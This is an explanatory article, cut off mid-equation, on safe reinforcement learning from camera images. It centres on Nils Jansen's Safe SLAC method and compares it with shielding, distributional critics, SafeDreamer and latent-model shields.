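# Nils Jansen on safe reinforcement learning from pixels

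## What does it mean for an agent that sees only pixels to be safe?

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error while limiting the harm they do. In October 2022 Yannick Hogewind, Thiago D. Simão, Tal Kachman and Nils Jansen released a method for the hard case where the agent receives only camera images. Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR the following year. The method, Safe SLAC, trains a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the future harm from an action, and uses those estimates to train a safer agent. Safe SLAC has no formal guarantee of safety because it lacks a shield, a mechanism that analyses a model of the environment and blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

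Jansen came to machine learning from formal verification, which uses mathematical analysis of a model to prove that a system has some property. His 2015 doctoral thesis at RWTH Aachen was about finding bugs in probabilistic systems, according to Radboud University's *Nils Jansen appointed Professor of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence*. He was an associate professor at Radboud, in Nijmegen, when the 2022 paper came out. In November 2023 he moved to Ruhr University Bochum, where he leads a research group that combines artificial intelligence with formal methods, and Radboud made him a full professor as well in September 2025. He also works on shields, although Safe SLAC does not use them.

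### States, images and latent states

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Over many episodes (separate attempts at the task), a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. At the start, the policy is close to random, which is harmless in a board game but can be dangerous when the agent controls a robot arm next to people.

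The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to each possible next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview article that Jansen co-wrote, gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid in a southwest wind. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability p, and the wind pushes it into cell 5B, which contains a building, with probability 1 − p. Anyone who knows the drone's cell and the value of p knows the exact immediate risk of that move.

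An agent that sees only pixels does not observe the state directly. Researchers model this partial observability with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of observations and a probability O(z|s) of receiving observation z in state s. One image is rarely enough to determine the state. A picture of a robot half a metre from a wall looks the same whether the robot is parked or about to hit the wall, because a still image does not show speed. Objects can also block the view. Hogewind and colleagues give the example of PointPush1, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a box to a goal while avoiding dangerous areas on the floor, and the box can block the robot's camera. A policy that uses only the current image then cannot account for a hidden danger zone, even if it was visible a second earlier.

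So the agent needs some form of memory. The textbook approach is to compute a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state given all observations and actions so far, and to choose actions based on it. But there are infinitely many beliefs, and computing an optimal policy is in general undecidable even when the entire model is known, as Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Images make the problem harder because of their size. Even a small colour image, 64 pixels on a side, consists of 12,288 numbers.

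Safe SLAC gets around this with a method from SLAC, an earlier algorithm without a safety component that Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues introduced in *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (2019). The method replaces the unseen true state with a latent state, a short vector that a neural network infers from past images and actions. At each step, the network uses the previous latent state, the last action and the new image to produce a probability distribution over the next latent state, and the algorithm samples from it. Since information carries over from step to step, the latent state can retain a danger zone after the box has covered it. The network is trained as part of a latent model, which predicts how the latent state changes and what images follow. In Safe SLAC, the model also predicts rewards and safety violations. Lee and colleagues concede that their approximation gives up some benefits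 of a full POMDP solution, such as reducing uncertainty. The latent state is also only an estimate. Missing a hazard that fills a few pixels adds little to the error in a predicted image, so a model trained on images alone might well leave the hazard out of the latent state, which is one reason to have the model predict safety violations too.

### The constrained problem

Hogewind and colleagues give the agent two separate signals at each step t: a reward r for progress on the task and a cost c for violating safety. They then look for the policy π that solves

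maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value, the average over all episodes the policy could produce. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less; with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The cost budget d is the highest average total cost allowed per episode.

The usual values of c and d come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei built at OpenAI and described in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By default, the cost is 1 in any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, and the Safe SLAC experiments also use 25. An agent can do something unsafe in 2.5 percent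 of its steps and stay within this budget. A person chooses the budget, and a cost that is always 0 or 1 counts touching a vase the same as entering a danger zone.

Only the agent's observations are pixels. The learning algorithm receives the cost signal separately, from a simulator that has the exact position of every hazard. Outside a simulator, someone would have to supply that signal.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons for using a separate cost instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. First, nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that eventually leads to good behaviour does not enforce safety requirements during training. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, illustrates the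 first reason with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate instead, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

Their experiments suggest that the two signals do conflict. Averaged over 18 Safety Gym tasks, adding an adjustable penalty of this kind to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, removed about 98 percent of its (normalised) cost above the budget, but also about 70 percent of its reward. The agents worked from simulated sensor readings, which are easier to learn from than images.

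Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Someone still has to write the cost function, and if it leaves out a kind of harm, an agent can meet its budget and still be unsafe. They answer that algorithms can learn costs from human feedback just as they learn rewards, and they conjecture that a rule like "do not strike a human" will carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. The conjecture is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

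### An average within budget, or a blocked action

"Safe" in the title of the 2022 paper refers to the inequality above, meaning that a policy is safe if its average total cost stays within the budget. Researchers who work on shields define safety differently. In the definition that Carr and colleagues use, the designer marks certain states as bad, and a policy meets the safety requirement only if it has zero probability of ever reaching one. The requirement applies to every policy the agent uses during training, including the poor early ones. A shield enforces this at each step by either replacing an unsafe action or giving the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Some shields allow a small probability of harm, but they too assess each action before the agent takes it.

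An invented example shows how much these two meanings differ. Suppose the budget is an average cost of 25 per episode. A robot finishes nine episodes out of ten with a cost of 0, but in the tenth it gets stuck in a danger zone and collects a cost of 240. Its average is 24, so it meets the budget. A second robot that collects a cost of 26 in every episode fails, even though the first robot's worst episode has a cost about nine times as high. A shield with a correct model and the danger zone marked as forbidden would have stopped both robots at the edge of the zone.

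The first robot is close to the worst case that the inequality permits. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) show in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if costs are never negative and average at most β, the worst fraction ε of episodes can still average as much as β/ε, plus a term for estimation error. With a budget of 25, β/ε for the worst tenth of episodes is 250. They write that most work in the field still relies on expected cost, and that averaging can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

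Simão, second author on the Safe SLAC paper, had made a similar point a year earlier in *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a two-step task in which each move earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, with a budget of 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the budget. But it moves twice in 81 percent of episodes (0.9 × 0.9), and the cost is then 2, which is over budget. The excess is only 0.05, so this example shows how often an average can hide a violation, while the 240 better shows how large the hidden violation can be.

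Yang and colleagues propose constraining the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. For the first robot, the CVaR of the worst tenth is 240, so the policy fails the constraint. This seems a clear improvement where rare disasters matter, but it still limits a statistic that the learning algorithm has to estimate from experience, and no step in the procedure blocks an action. Safe SLAC uses the plain average instead of CVaR.

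The two meanings also differ in when they apply. An agent without a shield has to do something harmful, usually many times, before its training data contain any evidence that the action is harmful. A budget is therefore a target for training, and the agent can exceed it by a wide margin during training. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, one drone delivered packages while another tried to collide with it. The delivery drone eventually learned to avoid collisions without a shield, but with one it never collided, in training or afterwards, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time.

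Tolerating some risk can be reasonable, though. In a second demonstration, with wind and buildings, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour and lowered its final reward, while shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 percent let it take a shorter route. A risk budget may be what the designer wants if the harm is a scuffed vase, but it is a poor description of safety where a single failure could kill someone.

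### Why Safe SLAC has no shield

Hogewind and colleagues decide against shielding because it requires extensive prior knowledge, in the form of at least a partial model of the environment. They cite work by Carr and colleagues, including Jansen, that specifies how partial the model may be. It can omit all probabilities and rewards, but it must contain every transition that can occur. If a robot can skid from one spot to another, even once in a million attempts, the model must include that skid. Extra transitions do not invalidate a shield meant only to avoid bad states, but a missing one can. With a weaker model, they write, it is generally impossible to construct a shield with the same hard guarantees.

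For a drone on a small grid, an engineer can write down such a model by hand. For a robot with a camera, the model must also specify which observations can occur in which state, because the shield has to work out from the observations which states the robot could be in. The possible images are too numerous to list, since the number of 64-by-64 colour images, at 256 brightness levels per value, has nearly 30,000 digits. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Safe SLAC learns from data which situations are unsafe instead of using a hand-built model, so its safety depends on how well a neural network estimates an average.

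## How does Safe SLAC learn to respect a safety limit, and how well did it do?

Safe SLAC consists of several neural networks that learn at the same time. A latent model turns camera images into a latent state. A reward critic estimates how much reward will follow a given action in that state, and a safety critic estimates how much cost will follow. The policy learns to prefer actions with high reward and low cost. An adjustable number, the Lagrange multiplier λ, sets how much cost counts against reward. Hogewind and colleagues took the latent model, the reward critic and the policy from SLAC with few changes. They added the safety critic, λ, and a cost prediction in the latent model.

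Training starts with 60,000 steps of random actions. The latent model then trains on this data for 30,000 updates before the policy starts learning. After that, the algorithm alternates between acting in the environment and updating all the networks on sequences from the replay buffer, a store of past experience.

### From images to a latent state

The latent state has only 232 numbers, compared with 12,288 in a camera image. Hogewind and colleagues divide it into one part of 32 numbers and another of 200. A new image directly affects the 32-number part. The model then computes the 200-number part from the 32 new numbers, the last action and the previous 200 numbers. The old 32 numbers don't directly influence the next step, so any memory of a danger zone that a box now hides has to be in the 200-number part.

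The training procedure adjusts the latent model to minimise this loss:

J(model) = E[ Σₜ ( − log p(xₜ₊₁|zₜ₊₁) − log p(rₜ₊₁|zₜ₊₁) − log p(cₜ₊₁|zₜ₊₁) + KL( q(zₜ₊₁|xₜ₊₁,zₜ,aₜ) ‖ p(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ) ) ) ]

Here x is an image, z a latent state, a an action, r a reward and c a cost, while p and q are probability distributions that the networks produce. The first three terms measure how poorly the model recovers the new image, the reward and the cost from the latent state. Each is the negative logarithm of the probability (for images and rewards, the probability density) that the model gave to what happened. The cost prediction is a yes or no. When the robot enters a danger zone, the cost term is about 0.1 if the model had given this a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it had given it 0.01. The model is therefore penalized heavily for leaving even a small hazard out of the latent state.

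The last term compares two distributions over the new latent state. The network that produces q receives the new image, whereas p depends only on the previous latent state and the action. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Reducing it trains p to predict what the new image will show. It also penalizes q for encoding details in the latent state that p could not have predicted.

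Safe SLAC's model treats each image as a prediction plus random noise. The larger the assumed variance of the noise, the less an error in a pixel adds to the loss. SLAC's developers had found that a small variance worked best for most tasks, but Hogewind and colleagues got better results with a large one, 0.4, probably because consecutive images from a camera on a moving robot can differ a lot.

Safe SLAC uses the model only to supply the latent state, and relies on the critics and the policy to choose actions. Since p predicts the next latent state without an image, the model could in principle also simulate the consequences of an action before the agent takes it.

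### The safety critic and the policy

The safety critic, written Qᶜ(z,a), estimates the discounted total cost that will follow if the agent takes action a in latent state z and then acts according to its current policy. Nobody has to wait for the end of an episode to train it, because its own estimate for the next step serves as part of the target. The loss is

J(critic) = E[ ½ ( Qᶜ(zₜ,aₜ) − ( cₜ + γ Q̄ᶜ(zₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) ) )² ]

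The inner bracket is the target, which adds the cost the agent just received to the discounted estimate for the next latent state and the action the policy would choose there. Q̄ᶜ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which makes learning more stable. If the critic predicts almost no cost and the robot then hits a vase, the error is large, and the update raises the estimate for that action in similar latent states. Over many updates, the estimates also rise for the earlier actions that led to the collision.

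The reward critic Qʳ works in much the same way. The policy π then minimises

J(policy) = E[ α log π(a|z) − Qʳ(z,a) + λ Qᶜ(z,a) ]

The first term, weighted by α, rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions, which keeps the agent exploring. The second term favours actions with a high reward estimate. The third, which Hogewind and colleagues added, penalises actions with a high cost estimate, in proportion to λ.

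Suppose that the critics estimate a reward of 10 and a cost of 3 for a short cut, and a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5 for a detour. Leaving the first term aside, the loss is −10 + 3λ for the short cut and −8 + 0.5λ for the detour. The policy learns to prefer the short cut when λ is below 0.8 and the detour when λ is above 0.8. The third term makes dangerous actions less attractive but doesn't forbid them, so if the short cut had an estimated reward of 100, the policy would still learn to take it at a λ of 1 or even 30.

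SLAC's policy took a short history of recent images and actions. Hogewind and colleagues gave the policy the latent state instead, and compared the two versions on PointGoal2, a task with many hazards. Both agents ended up safe, but the one with the latent state collected more reward. This is some evidence, from a single task, that the latent state retains useful information from further back.

### Why λ depends on real costs

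The algorithm has to find a suitable λ during training. Earlier work on fully observable tasks averaged the safety critic's estimates over situations in the replay buffer, then raised λ if the average was above the safety limit and lowered it if the average was below. Hogewind and colleagues tried this and found that errors in the critic's estimates prevented the agent from learning any safe policies. A standard remedy for such errors did not help.

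A biased critic already distorts the policy through the third term of the loss. If its estimates also set λ, the bias would distort the weight of that term too. For example, if the true cost of an episode is 40 and the critic's estimate corresponds to 20, λ would fall while the agent is breaking the limit. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the bias to the strong partial observability of the tasks, to learning from old experience that other versions of the policy produced, and to the critic's use of its own next-step estimate as a target. The bias also counts against building a shield by rejecting every action whose estimated cost exceeds some threshold, because an estimate too inaccurate to set λ is a weak basis for vetoing individual actions.

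Safe SLAC therefore sets λ from the cost that the agent really incurs in its training episodes, without discounting. The usual rule, as OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a safe-learning software library, gives it, is

λ ← max( λ + η (C − d), 0 )

where C is the cost, d the budget and η the learning rate, which controls the size of each change. With a cost of 40, a budget of 25 and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶, λ rises by 15 × 2×10⁻⁶, or 3×10⁻⁵. After an episode with a cost of 10 it would fall by the same amount, unless it reached zero first.

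Hogewind and colleagues describe the same behaviour, with the weight on the safety critic rising when the policy is unsafe and falling when it is safe. The equation in the October 2022 version of their paper does not match this description. In it, the algorithm minimises E[ λ Σₜ cₜ − d ], whose slope with respect to λ is the total cost. This would lower λ after any episode with a cost above zero, and the budget would have no influence. Minimising E[ −λ ( Σₜ cₜ − d ) ] would produce the behaviour in the text. The printed equation is almost certainly a misprint, since under it a higher learning rate would make the agent less safe, and in their experiments a higher rate made it safer.

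The paper gives two learning rates for λ: 2×10⁻⁶ in the main text and 2×10⁻⁴ in the appendix. If λ changed once per episode and every episode had a cost of 40, then over a million steps (1,000 episodes) it would rise by 0.03 at the lower rate and by 3 at the higher one. In the example above, the smaller rise would hardly affect the policy, while the larger one would reverse its choice. The paper's summary of the algorithm also places the update of λ inside the loop that runs at every step, which would make the total change far larger. Anyone repeating the experiments should check the rate in the released code's configuration file, which contains Hogewind and colleagues' default settings.

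### The 2022 experiments

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on SG6, a set of six Safety Gym tasks. In four of them, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. PointGoal1 and the more crowded PointGoal2 use a simple robot, CarGoal1 uses a car, and DoggoGoal1 uses a four-legged robot. In PointButton1 the simple robot has to press the right buttons, and in PointPush1 it has to push a box. The limit on cost was the usual 25 per episode. They trained an agent three times on each task, with different random seeds (starting values for the random numbers). They regularly paused training to measure the agent's average reward and cost over ten separate episodes.

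The main rival was LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022). LAMBDA also learns a latent model from 64-by-64 images, but trains its policy on experience that the model simulates. Because the model may be wrong, LAMBDA samples several plausible versions of it and simulates what would happen in each. It uses the highest reward estimate to encourage exploration and the highest cost estimate to encourage caution. In tests by As and colleagues, with five seeds per task, LAMBDA was the only method that stayed within the budget on all six tasks. The older algorithms in the comparison used simulated sensor readings instead of images.

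Safe SLAC ended with a higher reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 while staying within the budget. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this kind of gain to LAMBDA's pessimism, which leaves part of the cost budget unused. That is plausible, but an experiment by As and colleagues points somewhat the other way. When they replaced the highest estimates with averages over the sampled models, the policies were less safe and earned less reward. This change removed optimism about reward as well as pessimism about cost, so it does not show the effect of pessimism alone. Hogewind and colleagues' comparison with the results As and colleagues had published does not show it either, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

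The comparison on PointGoal2 is uneven because LAMBDA trained for one million steps and Safe SLAC for two million. After one million steps, Safe SLAC was within the safety budget, but its reward was slightly below LAMBDA's. It needed about 40 percent more steps to catch up, and then overtook LAMBDA. Hogewind and colleagues point out that LAMBDA's reward had levelled off before the millionth step, so more training might not have helped it much. This is plausible, but they did not run LAMBDA for longer to check. For someone with limited robot time, LAMBDA was the better choice on this task.

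Safe SLAC most clearly failed to meet the limit on DoggoGoal1, where it earned far more reward than any other method but had an average cost slightly over 25. When Hogewind and colleagues tripled the learning rate of λ, from 2×10⁻⁶ to 6×10⁻⁶, the cost dropped considerably and so did the reward. They conclude that the method makes a real trade-off between the two, and concede that it is sensitive to this rate. Setting a budget is supposed to spare the designer the search for the right penalty, but the designer still has to find a learning rate that works by training an agent and counting its violations.

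On PointPush1 the agent stayed within the budget but made little progress with the box, and LAMBDA had failed on the same task. The older algorithms with sensor readings did much better, which supports both teams' view that the problem is the box blocking the camera. The agent has to rely on its latent state for everything behind the box, and neither latent model was good enough for that. Staying within the budget is also not much of an achievement here, since a robot that hardly attempts the task has little need to enter a danger zone.

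Safe SLAC trained faster than LAMBDA. A million steps on PointGoal1 took 10 hours and 14 minutes, about 23 percent less than the 13 hours and 20 minutes LAMBDA needed on the same hardware. Most of the difference is probably because Safe SLAC doesn't use simulated experience, while LAMBDA uses 12 million simulated interactions per episode, according to As and colleagues. They estimate that the simple robot would need only about half an hour in real life to carry out a million steps, so nearly all of the training time for either method goes into computation.

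### Violations during training

These results describe agents at the end of training. Even an agent that exactly met the budget in every episode would accumulate a cost of 25,000 over a million training steps.

A real training run starts with 60,000 steps of random actions, the equivalent of at least 60 full episodes, taken with no regard for cost, so it does not start at the budget. After that, λ changes only in response to costs the agent has already incurred, and its low learning rate makes it change slowly. Safe SLAC's evaluation curves show how the policy's cost changes as it learns, but they leave out violations in the training episodes.

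As and colleagues did measure harm during training for LAMBDA. They added up the costs over all of training, divided by the number of steps, and called the result cost regret. On this measure LAMBDA did about as well as the older algorithms, even though its final policies were safer. They say that how to meet the constraints during learning, "and not only at the end of the training process", is an open question. They suggest that if a designer could tell the model in advance which states are costly, the agent might make its mistakes only in simulation. This would require some of the prior knowledge that Safe SLAC was meant to avoid.

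### A safety critic for the whole range of outcomes

Hogewind and colleagues proposed improving Safe SLAC with a better procedure for adjusting λ and a distributional safety critic, which estimates how likely each possible total cost is instead of only the average. Simão had already worked on such a critic for agents that observe the full state. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses the estimated distribution to control the risk of episodes with very high total cost.

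In 2023, Miranda and Bernardino of the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Brazil tried the idea on images. Their paper, *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, introduces DS-SLAC, which keeps Safe SLAC's latent model but replaces its safety critic. The new critic takes a fraction between 0 and 1 as an additional input and returns the matching quantile of the future cost. For 0.9, it estimates the cost that nine out of ten possible futures would not exceed.

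Such a critic provides the information an algorithm needs to limit the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. But Yang and colleagues' approach sets λ from the critic's estimates, and here Miranda and Bernardino ran into the same obstacle as Hogewind's team. Whenever they set λ from stored experience, learning became unstable and often produced an unsafe policy. They went back to setting λ from the real cost of each episode, and in the policy loss they averaged the critic's quantiles into a single number, so DS-SLAC learns about rare, high-cost outcomes but gives them no extra weight.

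They tested Safe SLAC on four of the six tasks, with three seeds each, and compared it with LAMBDA's published results. In the table below, reward is a multiple of the reward of PPO, a standard algorithm without any safety constraint. Excess cost is the amount above the budget as a fraction of PPO's, so zero means the agent stayed within the budget.

| Task | DS-SLAC: reward | DS-SLAC: excess cost | LAMBDA: reward | LAMBDA: excess cost |
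|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.237 | 0 | 1.077 | 0 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.555 | 0 | 1.284 | 0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0.577 | 0 | 5.400 | 0 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.902 | 0 |

DS-SLAC beat LAMBDA on the two easier tasks, as Safe SLAC had. On PointGoal2, DS-SLAC earned almost no reward and still went slightly over the budget. Hogewind and colleagues had published their results as graphs, so Miranda and Bernardino could compare DS-SLAC with Safe SLAC only by eye. They judge that DS-SLAC did significantly worse on both harder tasks.

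They suspect that on these tasks the new critic comes to overestimate cost, until the safety term dominates the policy loss and the agent stops pursuing reward. They think this may happen because λ follows the costs of the current policy while the critic learns from the stored experience of older policies, but they did not test this. Safe SLAC has the same mismatch and was less affected by it, so the mismatch alone cannot explain the difference.

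## Can a learned latent model check actions before they are taken?

An agent with a learned latent model can predict an action's consequences before taking it and choose a different action if they are bad. In published tests, agents that do this usually break safety rules less often than similar agents that don't, but they still break them. Safe SLAC has a latent model but does not use it this way. Researchers other than Jansen and his Safe SLAC co-authors developed the methods that do.

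### Planning in SafeDreamer

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes three agents built on DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning algorithm with a latent model. Two of them plan before every action. Each generates 500 random sequences of 15 actions, and the model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence. The agent discards the sequences whose predicted cost is over the limit, picks the remaining ones with the highest predicted reward, and generates new sequences similar to those. After six rounds, it takes the first action of a sequence from the final round, then plans again at the next step.

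The limit applies to a whole episode, so the agent scales up the predicted cost of each short sequence. A single predicted violation within the 15 steps then puts a sequence over the limit. If too few sequences are under the limit, the agent favours those with the lowest predicted cost, so it acts even when every option looks unsafe.

Huang and colleagues re-tested Safe SLAC and LAMBDA alongside their own agents on five image-based tasks, with two million training steps and five runs per task. Their headline result is that their agent BSRP-Lag had a cost 94.3 percent lower than LAMBDA's at a similar reward. But BSRP-Lag is the one that doesn't plan. Like LAMBDA, it uses simulated experience only to train its policy, so the result is little evidence for or against checking actions in advance.

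The re-test was also harder than the experiments in which Safe SLAC had done well, because Huang and colleagues lowered the cost limit from 25 per episode to 2, but easier in that the agents had a rear camera view as well as a front one. On PointPush1, where Safe SLAC and LAMBDA had both failed to cope with the box in 2022, SafeDreamer earned as much reward as plain DreamerV3, which ignores cost, and had almost no violations. The rear view may partly explain this result.

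Safe SLAC's cost fell at first and then levelled off, which Huang and colleagues attribute to errors in its latent model. They found that the size of the latent state and training on image reconstruction greatly affected how far their own agent could reduce cost. However, they did not vary Safe SLAC's model. They also kept its learning rate for λ, which Hogewind and colleagues had chosen for a limit of 25. The method is sensitive to this rate, so some of the remaining cost may come from tuning.

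Planning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It earned more reward than BSRP-Lag on PointButton1, where obstacles move. On PointPush1, the best strategy is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, but the planners rarely found it by sampling. Huang and colleagues also tried a planner that used the real simulator instead of a learned model. It still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1 because it looked only 15 steps ahead and had no critic to estimate later costs.

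### Latent shielding

Latent shielding lets an ordinary policy choose actions and intervenes only when one looks dangerous, whereas a planner like SafeDreamer's chooses every action itself. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced it to avoid the hand-built environment model that classical shields need. The agent learns a latent model together with a classifier that labels each latent state safe or unsafe. When the policy proposes an action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 futures that start with that action and then follow the policy, with a little random noise added to its actions. If more than a set fraction of these futures contain an unsafe state, the shield tries other actions until it finds one that looks safe. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

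In one test, the agent saw a grid world as 64-by-64 images and had to reach targets without entering red squares. The shield looked only two steps ahead. On a fixed grid, the agent averaged 0.30 violations per 500-step test episode with the shield and 2.25 without it. On randomly generated grids, it averaged 4.5 with the shield and 33.7 without it.

The shield was much less useful during training on the random grids, where it prevented only about 8 percent of violations (14,018 with the shield, 15,309 without it). An agent of this kind has to enter unsafe squares to learn what they look like. Jansen and his colleagues also tested a shield with access to the program behind the simulation, which could check every possible future. It allowed no violations on either kind of grid, during or after training. The first shield did worse because it had to learn its model and sample from it.

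An untrained model can make a shield harmful. If the classifier starts out labelling everything unsafe, the shield prevents exploration, and the agent never collects the data that would correct the classifier. Jansen and his colleagues introduced the shield gradually to avoid this. In the grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes, then on every third episode, then every second, and it was always on after episode 30. This improved the reward, but it leaves the agent unprotected when its policy is at its worst. They acknowledge that the method gives up the formal guarantees of classical shields.

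### Approximate model-based shielding

Two years later, in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) replaced the random fallback with a backup policy trained in the latent model to minimise cost without regard to reward. They also extended the look-ahead to 30 steps. The model simulates the first 15, and a safety critic estimates the cost of the rest.

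An action passes the check if the probability of no violation in the next n steps is at least 1 − Δ, where the designer chooses Δ. In the experiments, Δ was 0.1 and the shield simulated 512 futures at every step. To allow for an error of up to ε = 0.09 in the estimate, the shield required an estimated probability of at least 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99. The backup policy therefore took over if six or more of the 512 futures contained a violation.

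On five Atari games, the shielded agent had fewer violations during training than plain DreamerV3, with reductions ranging from 21 percent on Enduro to 97 percent on Kung-Fu Master. Its best scores were about as high as DreamerV3's or much higher. In these games, avoiding violations also tends to help the score. Goodall and Belardinelli had the resources for only one run per game, so the exact percentages mean little.

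The plain version gave erratic results in Safety Gym, where safety and reward conflict. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, suspect that the policy kept proposing the direct route through a danger zone while the shield kept braking. They added a penalty for predicted cost to the policy's training to teach it to propose safer actions. The table compares the simplest version of this agent with an unshielded DreamerV3 agent that has an adjustable cost penalty. The figures are averages over five runs, and the violations are those that occurred during training.

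| Task | Training frames | Violations: shielded | Violations: unshielded | Reward: shielded | Reward: unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.32 | 19.15 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.64 | 15.78 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.87 | 11.23 |

The shielded agent had 43 to 63 percent fewer violations and earned less reward on every task. The two agents also had different penalties, so the shield may not account for the whole difference. A count of 9,354 violations in a million frames is still about nine per thousand.

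### Too few simulations, or a wrong model

The shield's estimate can be off because it simulated too few futures, or because the model that produced them is wrong. Simulating more futures reduces only the first kind of error.

Suppose p is the probability that a simulated future is safe, and the shield estimates it by the fraction of safe futures among m independent simulations. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

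P( |estimate − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, gives m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). To be within 0.1 of p with 95 percent confidence, the shield needs ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 184.4 simulations, rounded up to 185. Running them in a latent model takes little compute. But p is the probability of safety in the model, and more simulations would not correct any difference between p and the probability in the real environment.

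The usual measure of the gap between the two is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the model's distribution over next states is within 0.01 of the true one in every state. Errors accumulate over the simulation because each step starts from a state that may already be wrong. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that after t steps the distance is at most 0.01 × t, which is 0.3 after 30 steps.

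The worst case is not far from this limit. Imagine a robot that has a 1 percent chance of an accident at every step, and a model in which accidents never happen. The model is off by only 0.01 per step, and every simulated future is safe. The robot's real chance of getting through 30 steps is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent, so the shield's estimate of 100 percent is off by 0.26. (A step in the proof of the 2023 paper's main theorem would limit this error to 0.15, which the example contradicts. The 2024 version does not have this problem.)

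The 2024 theorem covers both kinds of error. Let T(·|s) be the true distribution over next states under the agent's current policy, and T̂(·|s) the model's. The theorem assumes that, for every state s,

KL( T(·|s) ‖ T̂(·|s) ) ≤ ε² / (2n²)

Then m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) simulated futures are enough to estimate the true probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Half of ε allows for the model's error and the other half for sampling error.

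Goodall and Belardinelli used ε = 0.09, δ = 0.01 and a look-ahead of 30 steps. With these values, the assumption implies a total variation distance of at most 0.0015 per step, and the theorem requires 1,309 simulations. Their shield ran 512, which raises the allowed chance of failure from 1 percent to 25 percent. They report no measurement of the model's error. The guarantee also applies to each check separately, so even a shield that met all the conditions could make ten bad estimates, on average, in 1,000 checks.

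They concede that the assumption is strong and may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the entire state space, by which point it has already visited the dangerous states. They suggest that an accurate model of the states relevant to safety may be enough. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing which states those are.

A further theorem applies to agents that see only pixels. If the latent state retains everything in past images and actions that is relevant to the true state, the model's error about the next true state is no larger than its error about the next latent state. DreamerV3 reduces the latent error with the same kind of KL term as Safe SLAC. However, training reduces the average error over the experience collected so far, while the guarantee requires a limit on the error in every state. The guarantee also covers only actions that pass the check. After that, safety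 depends on the backup policy, which is another neural network trained in the same model.

### Is there still a way out?

Sampling futures shows how likely a violation is if the agent keeps to its current policy. A reckless policy can fail this check in a state where braking would still prevent the accident. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, determines whether some choice of actions can still avoid failure.

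Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, carry out this analysis in a latent model. A classifier, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z) that is negative if a failure has already happened. The value of a state is then

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[ V(z′) ] }

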